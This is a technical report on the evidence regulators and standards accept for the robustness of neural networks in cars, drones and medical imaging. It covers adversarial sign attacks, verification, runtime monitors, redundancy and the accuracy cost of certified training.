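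The Netherlands has proposed regulating vehicle AI through a management system that covers data, model development, verification and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the proposal would avoid product-specific AI tests and the re-approval of model updates. Carmakers could then more easily fix a network that fails in fog, but if retraining reduced certified robustness, only their own checks might reveal the loss. A sensible compromise would be for regulators to approve robustness tests for updates in advance, as the FDA could through a change control plan.

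Under UN Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, a carmaker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and must show for each vehicle type that it has assessed the risks, reduced them and tested its protections. The regulation's examples of threats include using a magnet to deceive a gearbox sensor, so an authority could reasonably expect a carmaker to consider tape on a road sign that deceives a camera. But the regulation doesn't specify which attacks on the neural network to test or a minimum effort for the tests. A carmaker that rates altered signs as a low risk could submit a file with no adversarial tests.

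### The EU rule for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that serve a fixed area or route, and to automated valet parking. It requires "operational safety", which covers hazards from missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. The vehicle must detect the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) and stop safely when it reaches them.

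The manufacturer must describe its scenarios, its test methods, the results and their uncertainty, which gives the approval authority more evidence of robustness than the basic description of a network does. The authority also audits the safety management system, carries out spot checks and tests the most relevant scenarios. The manufacturer could add a robustness certificate as supporting evidence, but the regulation doesn't require one.

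For some scenarios the regulation sets exact limits. If a road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact at unchanged speeds is longer than

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, $\rho$ is the time it needs to start braking, and $\tau$ is the time the brakes need to reach full force. For a vehicle with seated, belted passengers, $\beta = 6$ m/s², $\rho = 0.1$ s and $\tau = 0.3$ s. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the limit is 1.41 seconds.

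At 10 images a second, the allowed 0.1 seconds corresponds to a single image. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, or about seven images, before cutting in. If the network misses the road user in all of those images and in enough later ones to delay braking by half a second, the vehicle would hit the road user at about 33 km/h in a cut-in exactly at the limit. One misread image among twelve might do no harm. Unlike a track test, certified accuracy does not distinguish between these cases.

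A footnote in the regulation also gives an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation. The Commission based this limit on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with manually driven vehicles in similar service. For comparison, Kalra and Paddock's figure for American drivers equals about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour at 25 miles per hour.

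Supporting the limit directly with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of operation without a death. The EU's small-series scheme allows 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type a year, and 1,500 vehicles operating 12 hours a day would take more than four and a half years to accumulate those hours. A manufacturer could instead count dangerous failures, which are more common than deaths. If it could show that at most one in a hundred such failures kills someone, it would need to demonstrate a failure rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour, which takes 300,000 hours. It would also need evidence for the one-in-a-hundred ratio, perhaps from accident data at similar speeds.

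In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards removing the limit of 1,500 vehicles for this use. The vehicle may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with obstacles or road users in its path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in several positions, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the object. The authority should check that the object is no larger than a small child, because a larger one would make the test easier to pass.

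### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles on the market, investigate suspected defects and require recalls, but it does not approve a design before sale. No federal standard sets a robustness score for neural networks, so carmakers can release a vehicle without showing NHTSA a robustness certificate or attack results.

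Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA mainly sees the consequences of failures. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance, and NHTSA is seeking to renew this requirement in a streamlined form. Crash reports can reveal a pattern, such as cars hitting stationary vehicles at night, but they rarely establish how the network would have responded to a slightly different image. A carmaker has good reason to keep its robustness evidence, because NHTSA or a court may ask for it after a crash.

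US federal rules may move closer to the UN approach. Alongside Regulation 185, the UN has adopted a global technical regulation that countries without type approval can use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this regulation emphasises a safety case instead of a single performance metric. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including how it could relate to future American measures. But adopting the global text does not by itself change federal law, and NHTSA would need to write its own rule.

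### Altered signs and real cars

The best-known evidence that attackers could deceive a car comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from different angles and distances. A neural network built for research classified it as a speed limit sign in every photograph, and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. But the network only had to classify a picture of the sign, whereas a car must also find the sign in the scene.

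A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Neither study could show how common the weakness was among cars on the market.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They used three published attacks that make a sign undetectable, including RP2, the method from the 2018 study. They did not know the cars' networks, so they designed stickers to fool two public object detectors and hoped these would also work on the cars. They drove towards the signs at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park in sunny weather.

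Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which made five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two public detectors, there were 30 tests, each repeated three times.

| Attack | Success against unfamiliar networks in the original paper | Successful tests on real cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
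| All | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Laboratory scores predicted these results poorly. RP2 scored lowest of the three but reliably defeated one commercial system, while FTE scored highest and defeated none.

Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. By the zero-failure rule, an attack that fails in all three runs could still succeed up to 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

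One possible reason for the low success rate is that some cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. In such a car, an attack that hides a sign must keep it hidden for as long as the camera could detect it.

If an attack succeeds in 90% of images and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the attack hides the sign throughout the approach with a probability of only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The same memory helps attacks that create a false sign. If one succeeds in 10% of images, the car records a false sign with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of some published attacks in a similar way, rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less,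 even for attackers with full access to the network.

But memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, because the car without it resisted all six, and the two attacks that succeeded were against a car with it. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors probably matter too. An attacker could also buy the same car model and try stickers until one worked, so 2 out of 30 is not an upper limit on the success rate.

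These results give authorities a reason to ask for tests on the complete car as well as scores for the network. The carmaker should report missed signs and false signs separately, because memory reduces the risk of missed signs but increases the risk of false ones. Memory helps little with traffic lights, since a light that was green two seconds ago may now be red.

### Verifying object detectors

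The cars in these tests need an *object detector*, which draws boxes around objects and classifies them. Proving robustness is harder for a detector than for a classifier because the boxes can move, appear or disappear.

Engineers usually judge a predicted box by its *intersection over union* (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the correct box is 20 pixels wide and 20 high, and a verifier has proved that each edge of the predicted box is off by at most 2 pixels. In the worst case, the predicted box is 2 pixels too small on every side and measures 16 by 16 pixels. Its IoU is then $256/400 = 0.64$, which passes a common threshold of 0.5.

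A careless calculation would give a lower bound of only 0.36. It would combine the smallest possible intersection, 256 pixels, with the largest possible predicted box, 24 by 24, for a union of $400 + 576 - 256 = 720$. No single box can have both, but the calculation treats them as independent, just as interval bounds did with quantities in the toy network. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to calculate tight bounds on the IoU from bounds on the box's edges, which was tested on detectors for runways and handwritten digits.

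The verifier must first obtain those bounds on the edges, but production networks are too large for most methods. According to Fink and colleagues' 2025 review, the best tools have verified properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs. YOLO v5, one of the public detectors that Wang and colleagues used, typically takes colour images of 640 × 640 pixels. The first layer of its small version alone produces about 3.3 million values and uses a smooth activation function that is harder to bound than a ReLU. The 2025 verification competition included only a simplified YOLO, and the leading tool produced no certificates even for the competition's much smaller traffic-sign classifiers.

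Randomized smoothing can handle larger detectors because it only needs to run them. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median position of each box edge. If an attacker changes the image by an $\ell_2$ distance equal to the noise level $\sigma$, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original positions. This gives a statistical guarantee for the box but requires many runs per image and a rule for matching boxes across the noisy copies.

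A carmaker could also divide the task between two networks. The first finds the traffic light and crops the image around it, and the second, which is small enough to verify, decides the colour. Current verifiers can handle a crop of 32 × 32 pixels. The proof of the colour decision would apply only if the first network found the light and placed the crop correctly. Shifting the crop by even one pixel would take it outside the 2-step set, so the carmaker would also have to prove that the colour decision tolerates such shifts.

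## Can monitors and backups reduce the evidence a network needs?

Splitting traffic-light recognition between two networks makes one of them easier to verify, but the car still depends on both. A developer can instead add simpler parts that keep the product safe when the network is wrong. The safety claim then depends mainly on those parts, which may be much easier to test or prove correct.

### A monitor with a conventional fallback

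Drone makers can follow a design of this kind in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an American standard known as F3269. It adds four parts to the network:

- An *input manager* checks sensor data before the other parts use them, for example by rejecting a compass reading of 400 degrees.
- A *safety monitor* watches the network's output, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both.
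- A *recovery function* is a simpler fallback that keeps the aircraft safe.
- A *switch* passes on the output of either the network or the fallback, as the monitor directs.

Suppose a neural autopilot must never take a drone below 30 m. The drone descends at up to 5 m/s, the monitor and switch need 0.3 seconds to react, and the fallback slows the descent by 2.5 m/s every second. At that maximum speed, the drone falls 1.5 m before the fallback takes over and another 5 m before it levels out. The monitor must therefore act at 36.5 m or higher. If the drone climbs back above that height, the monitor can return control to the network.

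The protection covers only conditions in which both a monitor and a fallback work. If $M_j$ is the set of conditions in which monitor $j$ detects misbehaviour, and $F_i$ the set in which fallback $i$ keeps the aircraft safe, the permitted operating range is

$$\Big(\bigcup_i F_i\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j M_j\Big).$$

If the only fallback can handle winds of up to 10 m/s, the drone must stay on the ground in stronger winds, even if the network flies well in them.

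This design can greatly reduce the testing that the network needs. Suppose the network would take the drone below 30 m once in 100 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to prevent this in one case out of 100,000. The drone then breaks the limit about once in ten million hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing the network's rate takes about 300 hours of testing, instead of the 30 million needed to show the drone's rate directly. Showing the failure rate of the monitor and fallback takes 300,000 trials, but these can be short simulations, and a proof may replace some of them. The trials must include the situations that the network's mistakes create, such as a steep dive in a turn, because the fallback may be weakest there.

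The added monitor, switch and fallback need strong evidence themselves. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain that these parts need the assurance level the network's function would have required. If that is DAL A, the strictest aviation level, all three need DAL A. In return, the developer may be able to retrain the network after approval with few changes to the approved parts.

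The approach suits the drone because an altimeter can measure height without the network. A monitor that checked every traffic light would have to recognise the light's colour, which is the task the carmaker gave to the network. The carmaker could add a radar system that brakes for crossing traffic. That would prevent some crashes after a misread light, but it would not make the car stop at red.

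### A safety net of stored answers

If engineers already have a table of correct answers, they can use the network to compress it and store corrections wherever the network is wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two simplified, open-source aircraft collision-avoidance systems. HCAS recommends turns, and VCAS recommends climbs or descents. Both are based on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

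The tables list the best advice at points on a grid of possible encounters. An HCAS point, for instance, combines a distance, a bearing, a relative heading, a time to closest approach and the previous advice. Christensen and colleagues built each safety net as follows:

1. They trained small networks on every point in the table. They kept no separate test set, because the networks only had to memorise the table.
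2. They ran the networks at every point and compared the advice with the table.
3. They stored each point where the two disagreed, together with the correct advice.
4. In operation, the program rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point. It returns the stored correction if there is one, and otherwise runs the network.

The combined system therefore gives the table's answer at every grid point, no matter how poor the network is. A better network only shortens the list of corrections. Christensen and colleagues tried networks with different depths, widths and activation functions, training each version five times. ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons worked best.

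| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per answer, without a graphics processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

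Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, and both produce answers far faster than the required one per second.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB that a reduced ACAS Xu table needs, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But that table belongs to a larger system and stores scores for every advisory option. A list of only the best advice, with one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. In both examples, the safety net is larger than the list it replaces. The researchers estimate that a more compact format for the corrections could shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, so the method may still save memory on larger tables.

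The evidence is more convincing than the compression, because the generalisation gap that EASA asks applicants to bound is zero at every grid point. The claim by Christensen and colleagues that the full comparison also meets EASA's objectives for stability and robustness is less certain, because their guarantee does not cover the space between grid points. HCAS stores angles 9 degrees apart, so a small measurement error can move an encounter to a neighbouring point with different advice. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net, from 2021, that used verifiers to check 304,000 continuous boxes instead of single points, but only for fixed speeds and a time to closest approach of zero.

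The real systems are also much larger. In HCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, whereas ACAS Xu must handle speeds from zero to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for ACAS Xu would have 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. They present their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of a certified product's size.

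A safety net of this kind needs a list of all possible inputs and the right answer for each, so it can't be used for networks that take camera images. It also doesn't protect against false inputs. If another aircraft reports the wrong position, the safety net returns the correct advice for the reported position, which may be wrong for the actual one.

### Redundant channels and common causes

A carmaker without a table of answers could run two networks on separate cameras and let the car proceed only if both classify the light as green. The car would then run a red light only if both networks were wrong, but it would stop unnecessarily more often, because an error by either network could cause a stop. With three networks, the car can follow the majority, so a single network's error would not make it run a red light or stop at a green one.

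If each of two channels fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}.$$

Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures has a cause that affects both. The probability becomes

$$\beta \times 10^{-4} + \big((1-\beta) \times 10^{-4}\big)^2.$$

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail in the same hour |
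|---|---|
| None | $10^{-8}$ |
| 0.01% | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 1% | $10^{-6}$ |
| 10% | $10^{-5}$ |

If 1% of failures have a cause common to both channels, the pair is about 100 times less reliable than it would be if the channels failed independently. A third channel does not help if the same cause affects it too. Confirming by testing that both channels fail together less than once in a million hours would take 3 million hours of joint operation without a double failure.

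For camera networks, shared training images and low sun are common causes of this kind. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often networks made mistakes on the same images. Even when the networks differed in training data, design and starting weights, their errors had a correlation of nearly 0.60. For two channels with error probability $p$ and correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

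$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each network makes a dangerous error with probability $p = 10^{-4}$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.6$, both err together with probability of about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, so the second network removes only 40% of the dangerous errors. The correlation comes from small academic image collections, on which errors are far more common, and it could be higher or lower for rare failures on the road.

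Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, in their most favourable case, using two networks with independent errors would reduce the test data needed from 1.5 trillion images to 52 million. They could train the correlation between the networks' errors down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving each network a different simulated sensor view reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to achieve the full saving. This favours pairing a camera with a different kind of sensor over adding a second camera network.

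An attacker can also cause both channels to fail together. The sticker attacks on real cars mostly failed, but those attackers did not know the cars' networks. An attacker with access to both channels can search for a change that fools both, so a low correlation between their failures in normal driving is weak evidence that they would fail independently under attack.

### How standards give credit for architecture

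In aviation, ARP4754B gives the general principles for assigning development assurance levels (DALs) to functions and to the items that perform them. The detailed procedure has moved to a companion document, ARP4761A, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*. Under the established rule, if only the combined failure of two parts would be catastrophic, the applicant can develop both to DAL B, or one to DAL A and the other to a level as low as DAL C. This reduction is allowed only if the parts are independent.

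Aviation authorities in Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada have agreed on how to judge independence in critical systems on large aeroplanes. Their report, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, distinguishes independence of function from independence of development. Writing the same requirement in two ways does not produce two independent functions. Using different compilers protects against a compiler fault, but not against a mistake in the requirements that both programs follow. By the same reasoning, two network designs trained on one flawed set of images share the flaw. The report recommends a simpler alternative function that behaves differently and uses fewer sensors. A monitor counts as protection against an error only if that error cannot affect the monitor or its response.

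The authorities also want applicants to treat development errors qualitatively, without assigning them probabilities. If an authority classes a network's learned mistakes as development errors, the applicant could not rely on the $10^{-8}$ calculation for them. The calculation is better suited to random hardware failures. EASA also refuses to lower the level of a machine-learning component inside a larger system, which further limits the credit for monitors and backups.

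Carmakers can divide a safety requirement between redundant parts, which is called *ASIL decomposition*. According to the software vendor No Magic, a requirement at ASIL D can be split into two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one under ordinary quality management (QM). The carmaker could therefore assign ASIL D to a conventional monitor and only QM to the network. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that each part inherits the original level if the parts are not sufficiently independent. The carmaker would then have to develop both the monitor and the network to ASIL D.

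Decomposition does not solve the problem of a camera that works as designed but misreads a light. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) points out that it concerns development faults, not random hardware failures, and the part of the standard that contains it excludes nominal performance from its scope (ISO, 2018). The carmaker still needs evidence under ISO 21448, the standard for misperception. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that weak perception in a QM component can still critically affect safety. Labelling the network QM is therefore reasonable only if the monitor catches its perception errors as well as its software faults.

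### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether the network is receiving the kind of input it learned from. This is easy for a system with a few numerical inputs, such as HCAS, where a range check detects any encounter outside the table. An image has no such limits, so developers use a detector that scores how much the image differs from the training data. The detector may use the network's confidence, or compare the network's internal values with those for the training images. If the score passes a threshold, the product switches to its fallback.

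Researchers usually test these detectors on ordinary images mixed with images from another collection. The results depend heavily on that collection, because a handwritten digit is much easier to distinguish from a traffic scene than a new traffic light design is. No single detection rate applies to all products, so the carmaker has to measure the rate for its own camera and operational design domain (ODD). ASTM's F3269 recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate but does not set one.

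Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million images produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At 10 images a second, the car's detector would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one an hour, the carmaker would have to raise the threshold, which lets more unfamiliar images through, or wait for several alarms in a row, which delays the response. The lung-scan company could tolerate the 1% rate because its fallback is a radiologist. In a hospital with 200 scans a day, the radiologist would have about two extra scans to read each day.

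Missed detections also limit how much evidence the detector can replace. If the car meets a dangerous unfamiliar scene once in 1,000 hours and the detector misses 5% of these scenes, undetected ones occur at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, 500 times a target of $10^{-7}$. The carmaker's network also misclassified 100 of 1,000 familiar, undisturbed test images, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot be expected to flag most of them.

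Deliberate attacks are harder to detect than unfamiliar scenes. An attacker who knows about the detector needs an input that the network gets wrong and the detector accepts. This is harder than fooling the network alone, but many detectors are neural networks themselves or rely on the internal values of the network they protect, so one change to the input can affect both. Many published defences failed once attackers took them into account. Testers should therefore attack the network and detector together. They should also check whether an attacker can trigger false alarms, since a car that keeps stopping in traffic is dangerous.

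A monitor gives stronger protection if it measures something the attacker cannot influence. The drone's height limit works whether the autopilot dives because of fog, a training fault or an attack, as long as nobody has tampered with the altimeter.

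## How can a developer choose the evidence for a given system?

No authority in the three sectors prescribes one mix of certificates, attacks, field tests and monitors, so each developer has to propose a mix and defend it. Research reviews offer limited help. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, surveyed 229 papers published from 2015 to 2020, mainly with transport in mind. They found that datasets and models varied little and that researchers mostly studied robustness, uncertainty and verification separately. Their survey did not cover security. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, compares research methods with the needs of aviation, medicine and industrial control. In 2022 it was unclear which methods both met those sectors' strict standards and worked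 in practice.

### A procedure in five steps

The following order puts the questions that can save the most work first.

1. Name the hazard and decide whether an adversary is plausible. "The car runs a red light" is a hazard, but "the network is not robust" is not. An adversary is plausible if someone would gain from a wrong output and can alter or choose the input.
2. Try to write the disturbance as a set. Engineers can do this for a range of fog densities or a sticker of limited size, but not for a wet windscreen in low sun.
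3. Run a verifier on a small sample. With 100 test images and a limit of 100 seconds each, this takes less than three hours. If most answers are "unknown", the developer can train a network that is easier to certify, use randomized smoothing or give up the certificate.
4. Find out what the authority's text accepts before paying for the evidence. An unusual method may need the authority's agreement first.
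5. Assign every remaining claim to tests, a monitor or a narrower operational design domain (ODD). If none of these can support a claim, record it as unsupported.

The second column of the table below lists evidence that a regulator's text or a recognised standard mentions. The last two columns are inferences from the research.

| Claim | Evidence in a regulator's text or standard | Further evidence (inference) | Main gap (inference) |
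|---|---|---|---|
| The output tolerates sensor noise | Test cases with expected noise (EASA's LM-12, the FDA's draft guidance) | Certificates for small pixel changes; large random samples of measured noise | Real noise can fall outside the certified set, and each certificate covers one stored image |
| The output is acceptable over the whole input range | Formal proof of a precise requirement (DO-333, written for ordinary code) | The same kind of proof for trained weights, if the network has few inputs | Nobody can write such a requirement for all images |
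| The product works in natural conditions | Bad-weather tests (EASA's LM-13), data from independent hospitals (FDA draft), scenario tests (EU rule for driverless vehicles) | Simulators checked against reality; proofs over a formula for fog | Rare combinations of conditions, and changes after release |
| Deliberate attacks fail | Adversarial test cases (EASA's LM-13); measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" (Article 15 of the AI Act) | Adaptive attacks by outsiders; certificates for the changes an attacker can make | Attackers can leave the certified set, and failed attacks do not rule out better ones |
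| Dangerous failures are rarer than a target | Statistical testing (IEC 61508) | Failure-free operation of one unchanged version; separate tests of a monitor and fallback | Strict targets take millions of hours |

### The price of a certificate

A certificate can reduce accuracy, slow the product down and add work to every update. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, measured how much accuracy several certified training methods lose. They used a standard seven-layer network and searched for the best trade-offs between accuracy on undisturbed images and certified accuracy. The table below shows two of their CIFAR-10 results.

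The break-even calculation for tumour scans in the medical section also works here. Let $q$ be the share of images that an attacker alters within the limit, $a$ the accuracy that the robust network loses on undisturbed images, and $r$ its certified accuracy. If every attack defeats the ordinary network, the robust network is guaranteed to make fewer errors overall only if

$$rq > a(1-q), \quad \text{which means} \quad q > \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

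The last column gives this break-even share. The ordinary network is the undefended one from *TARO*.

| CIFAR-10 network | Limit on changes | Accuracy, undisturbed | Robust accuracy | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 steps per pixel | 95.2% | 0% under attack | – |
| Certified training | 2 steps per pixel | 79.9% | 64.5% certified | 19% |
| Certified training | 8 steps per pixel | 54.2% | 35.3% certified | 54% |
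| LipNeXt | $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% certified | 3% |
| Best on RobustBench | 8 steps per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% under AutoAttack | 2% |

With no attackers, certified training for 2 steps adds about 15 errors per 100 images. Attackers would have to alter nearly one image in five before the certificates offset these extra errors. If every error does the same harm, this training would make a rarely attacked product more dangerous.

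These figures are rough. The seven-layer network is small, so it would probably also be less accurate than the *TARO* network after ordinary training. On the other hand, Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings on the test images, as is common in the field, and their results were always worse when they tuned on separate images. A score above 54% is also achievable, because Lipschitz networks lead at 8 steps, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). LipNeXt's 3% is too low, since an ordinary network would withstand some attacks within such a small radius. The RobustBench network has no certificates, and a better attack could lower its score.

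The break-even share also depends on how much harm each error does. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share for certified training at 2 steps falls from 19% to about 0.24%, or one image in 420. Nobody can measure the rate of future attacks, but a developer can consider whether a rate that high is plausible for the product.

Too much noise in randomized smoothing also lowers accuracy on undisturbed images, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains. Running the model fewer times per decision saves time but weakens the certificates. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates how much certified accuracy is lost with $n$ runs per image compared with an unlimited number. Averaged over possible thresholds, the loss is at most about $z_\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where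 $z_\alpha$ is about 3.1 for an error probability of 0.001. This limit is about 31 percentage points for 100 runs, 10 for 1,000 and 1 for 100,000.

Renewing the certificates after each update takes computing time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the networks they had selected for one training method at 2 steps, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and left the set of best compromises unchanged. A developer could use the shorter limit for routine updates, but should fix it in advance, because a longer limit can raise certified accuracy even when the network hasn't changed.

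### A collision-avoidance network with five inputs

Suppose a drone maker wants to use a network that turns five numbers into one of five instructions, like those for ACAS Xu. The hazard is advice that leads to a collision. Engineers can write the range of possible encounters as a set, and the leading verifier solved all 186 competition instances on the ACAS Xu networks. The drone maker can therefore get proofs without certified training, and so without losing accuracy. The proofs are also quick enough to repeat after each retraining.

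The drone maker should prove safety properties rather than try to prove that small measurement errors never change the advice. The advice has to change somewhere between "turn left" and "turn right", and a tiny error near that boundary can flip it, so no useful network can give the same answer in a neighbourhood of every input. But a rule such as "never answer 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is close ahead" can hold on both sides of the boundary. Engineers can allow for measurement errors by proving the rule over a larger region. If the rule applies up to 2,000 m and the measured distance may be wrong by 50 m, they prove it up to 2,050 m.

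The decision here is to certify. The drone maker proves each property over its full range, with the converted weights that the drone will use in flight. It tests the program on the flight computer and simulates whole encounters in which both aircraft move. If a table of correct answers exists, it also compares the network with the table at every grid point. This evidence does not show protection against false position reports, cover dangers that no property describes, or support any numerical failure rate. EASA's initial policy excludes networks from the two highest assurance levels, so the drone maker should first apply for an advisory function whose failure would do limited harm.

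### An X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells hospitals a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and puts the most urgent ones at the top of the radiologist's list. The network could miss pneumonia, or detect it with such low confidence that a very sick patient waits for hours. The most likely cause of either error is a new hospital or scanner, and no small perturbation set describes the changes these cause in the images. An adversary is much less plausible in a hospital that protects its images.

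Existing certificates for X-rays leave many images uncovered. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 61.9% on a public collection of chest X-rays at a radius of 0.5, and 41.4% at a radius of 1.0 with more smoothing noise.

A certificate for the label would not protect the order of the list anyway. If a disturbance lowers the network's confidence in pneumonia from 95% to 51%, the label is unchanged and the certificate remains valid, but the patient moves down the list. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to certify *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are correct. They sorted answers into ranges of confidence and, for each range, added up three quantities:

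- the measured difference between confidence and accuracy on undisturbed images;
- an allowance for sampling error;
- the steepest slope of the confidence among the images in the range, multiplied by the radius of the disturbance.

The sum is meant to be an upper limit on miscalibration under any disturbance within the radius, but this is unproven because Fillioux and colleagues measure the slope only at each original image, and the confidence may change faster elsewhere within the radius. In tests on eight medical image collections, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the confidence ranges. On three other collections whose test images differed from the training images, it held for only 23% to 57% of the ranges with one common type of network. The limit was also loose for two of the networks, differing from the measured miscalibration by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, even on familiar data. This is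 too imprecise to show that a list is in the right order.

The company should therefore use ordinary training and certify nothing in the first version. It should spend the money on X-rays from independent hospitals, and on tests with measured scanner noise, small rotations and different exposures. Each test should check the model's confidence as well as its label, and should be repeated after every update. This evidence would not support claims about tampered images or scanners missing from the study. Access controls and signed images can reduce the risk of tampering, and monitoring after release can detect problems with new scanners.

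The decision is different for an app that classifies skin lesions from photographs taken by patients and settles insurance claims automatically, because a patient may profit from a particular result. Its developer should add attack tests by an outside team and consider certificates of robustness to changes in rotation and brightness.

### A pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian recognition in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. If the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then rejects detections that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow, limited to a rural road in clear daylight with a maximum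 speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Proofs are not feasible for detectors of this size. Borg and colleagues relied on tests, which they consider much more mature than formal verification for such networks. They left out attacks because ISO 21448, the standard they followed for misperception, excludes them. The table shows results on simulated images not used in training.

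| | Requirement | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network alone failed the requirement on false detections. Adding the monitor allowed the system to meet both requirements, but the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. More than 90% of the additional misses involved male construction workers. The development data contained none, although a car could easily encounter one on a rural road, so the monitor often treated them as unfamiliar objects.

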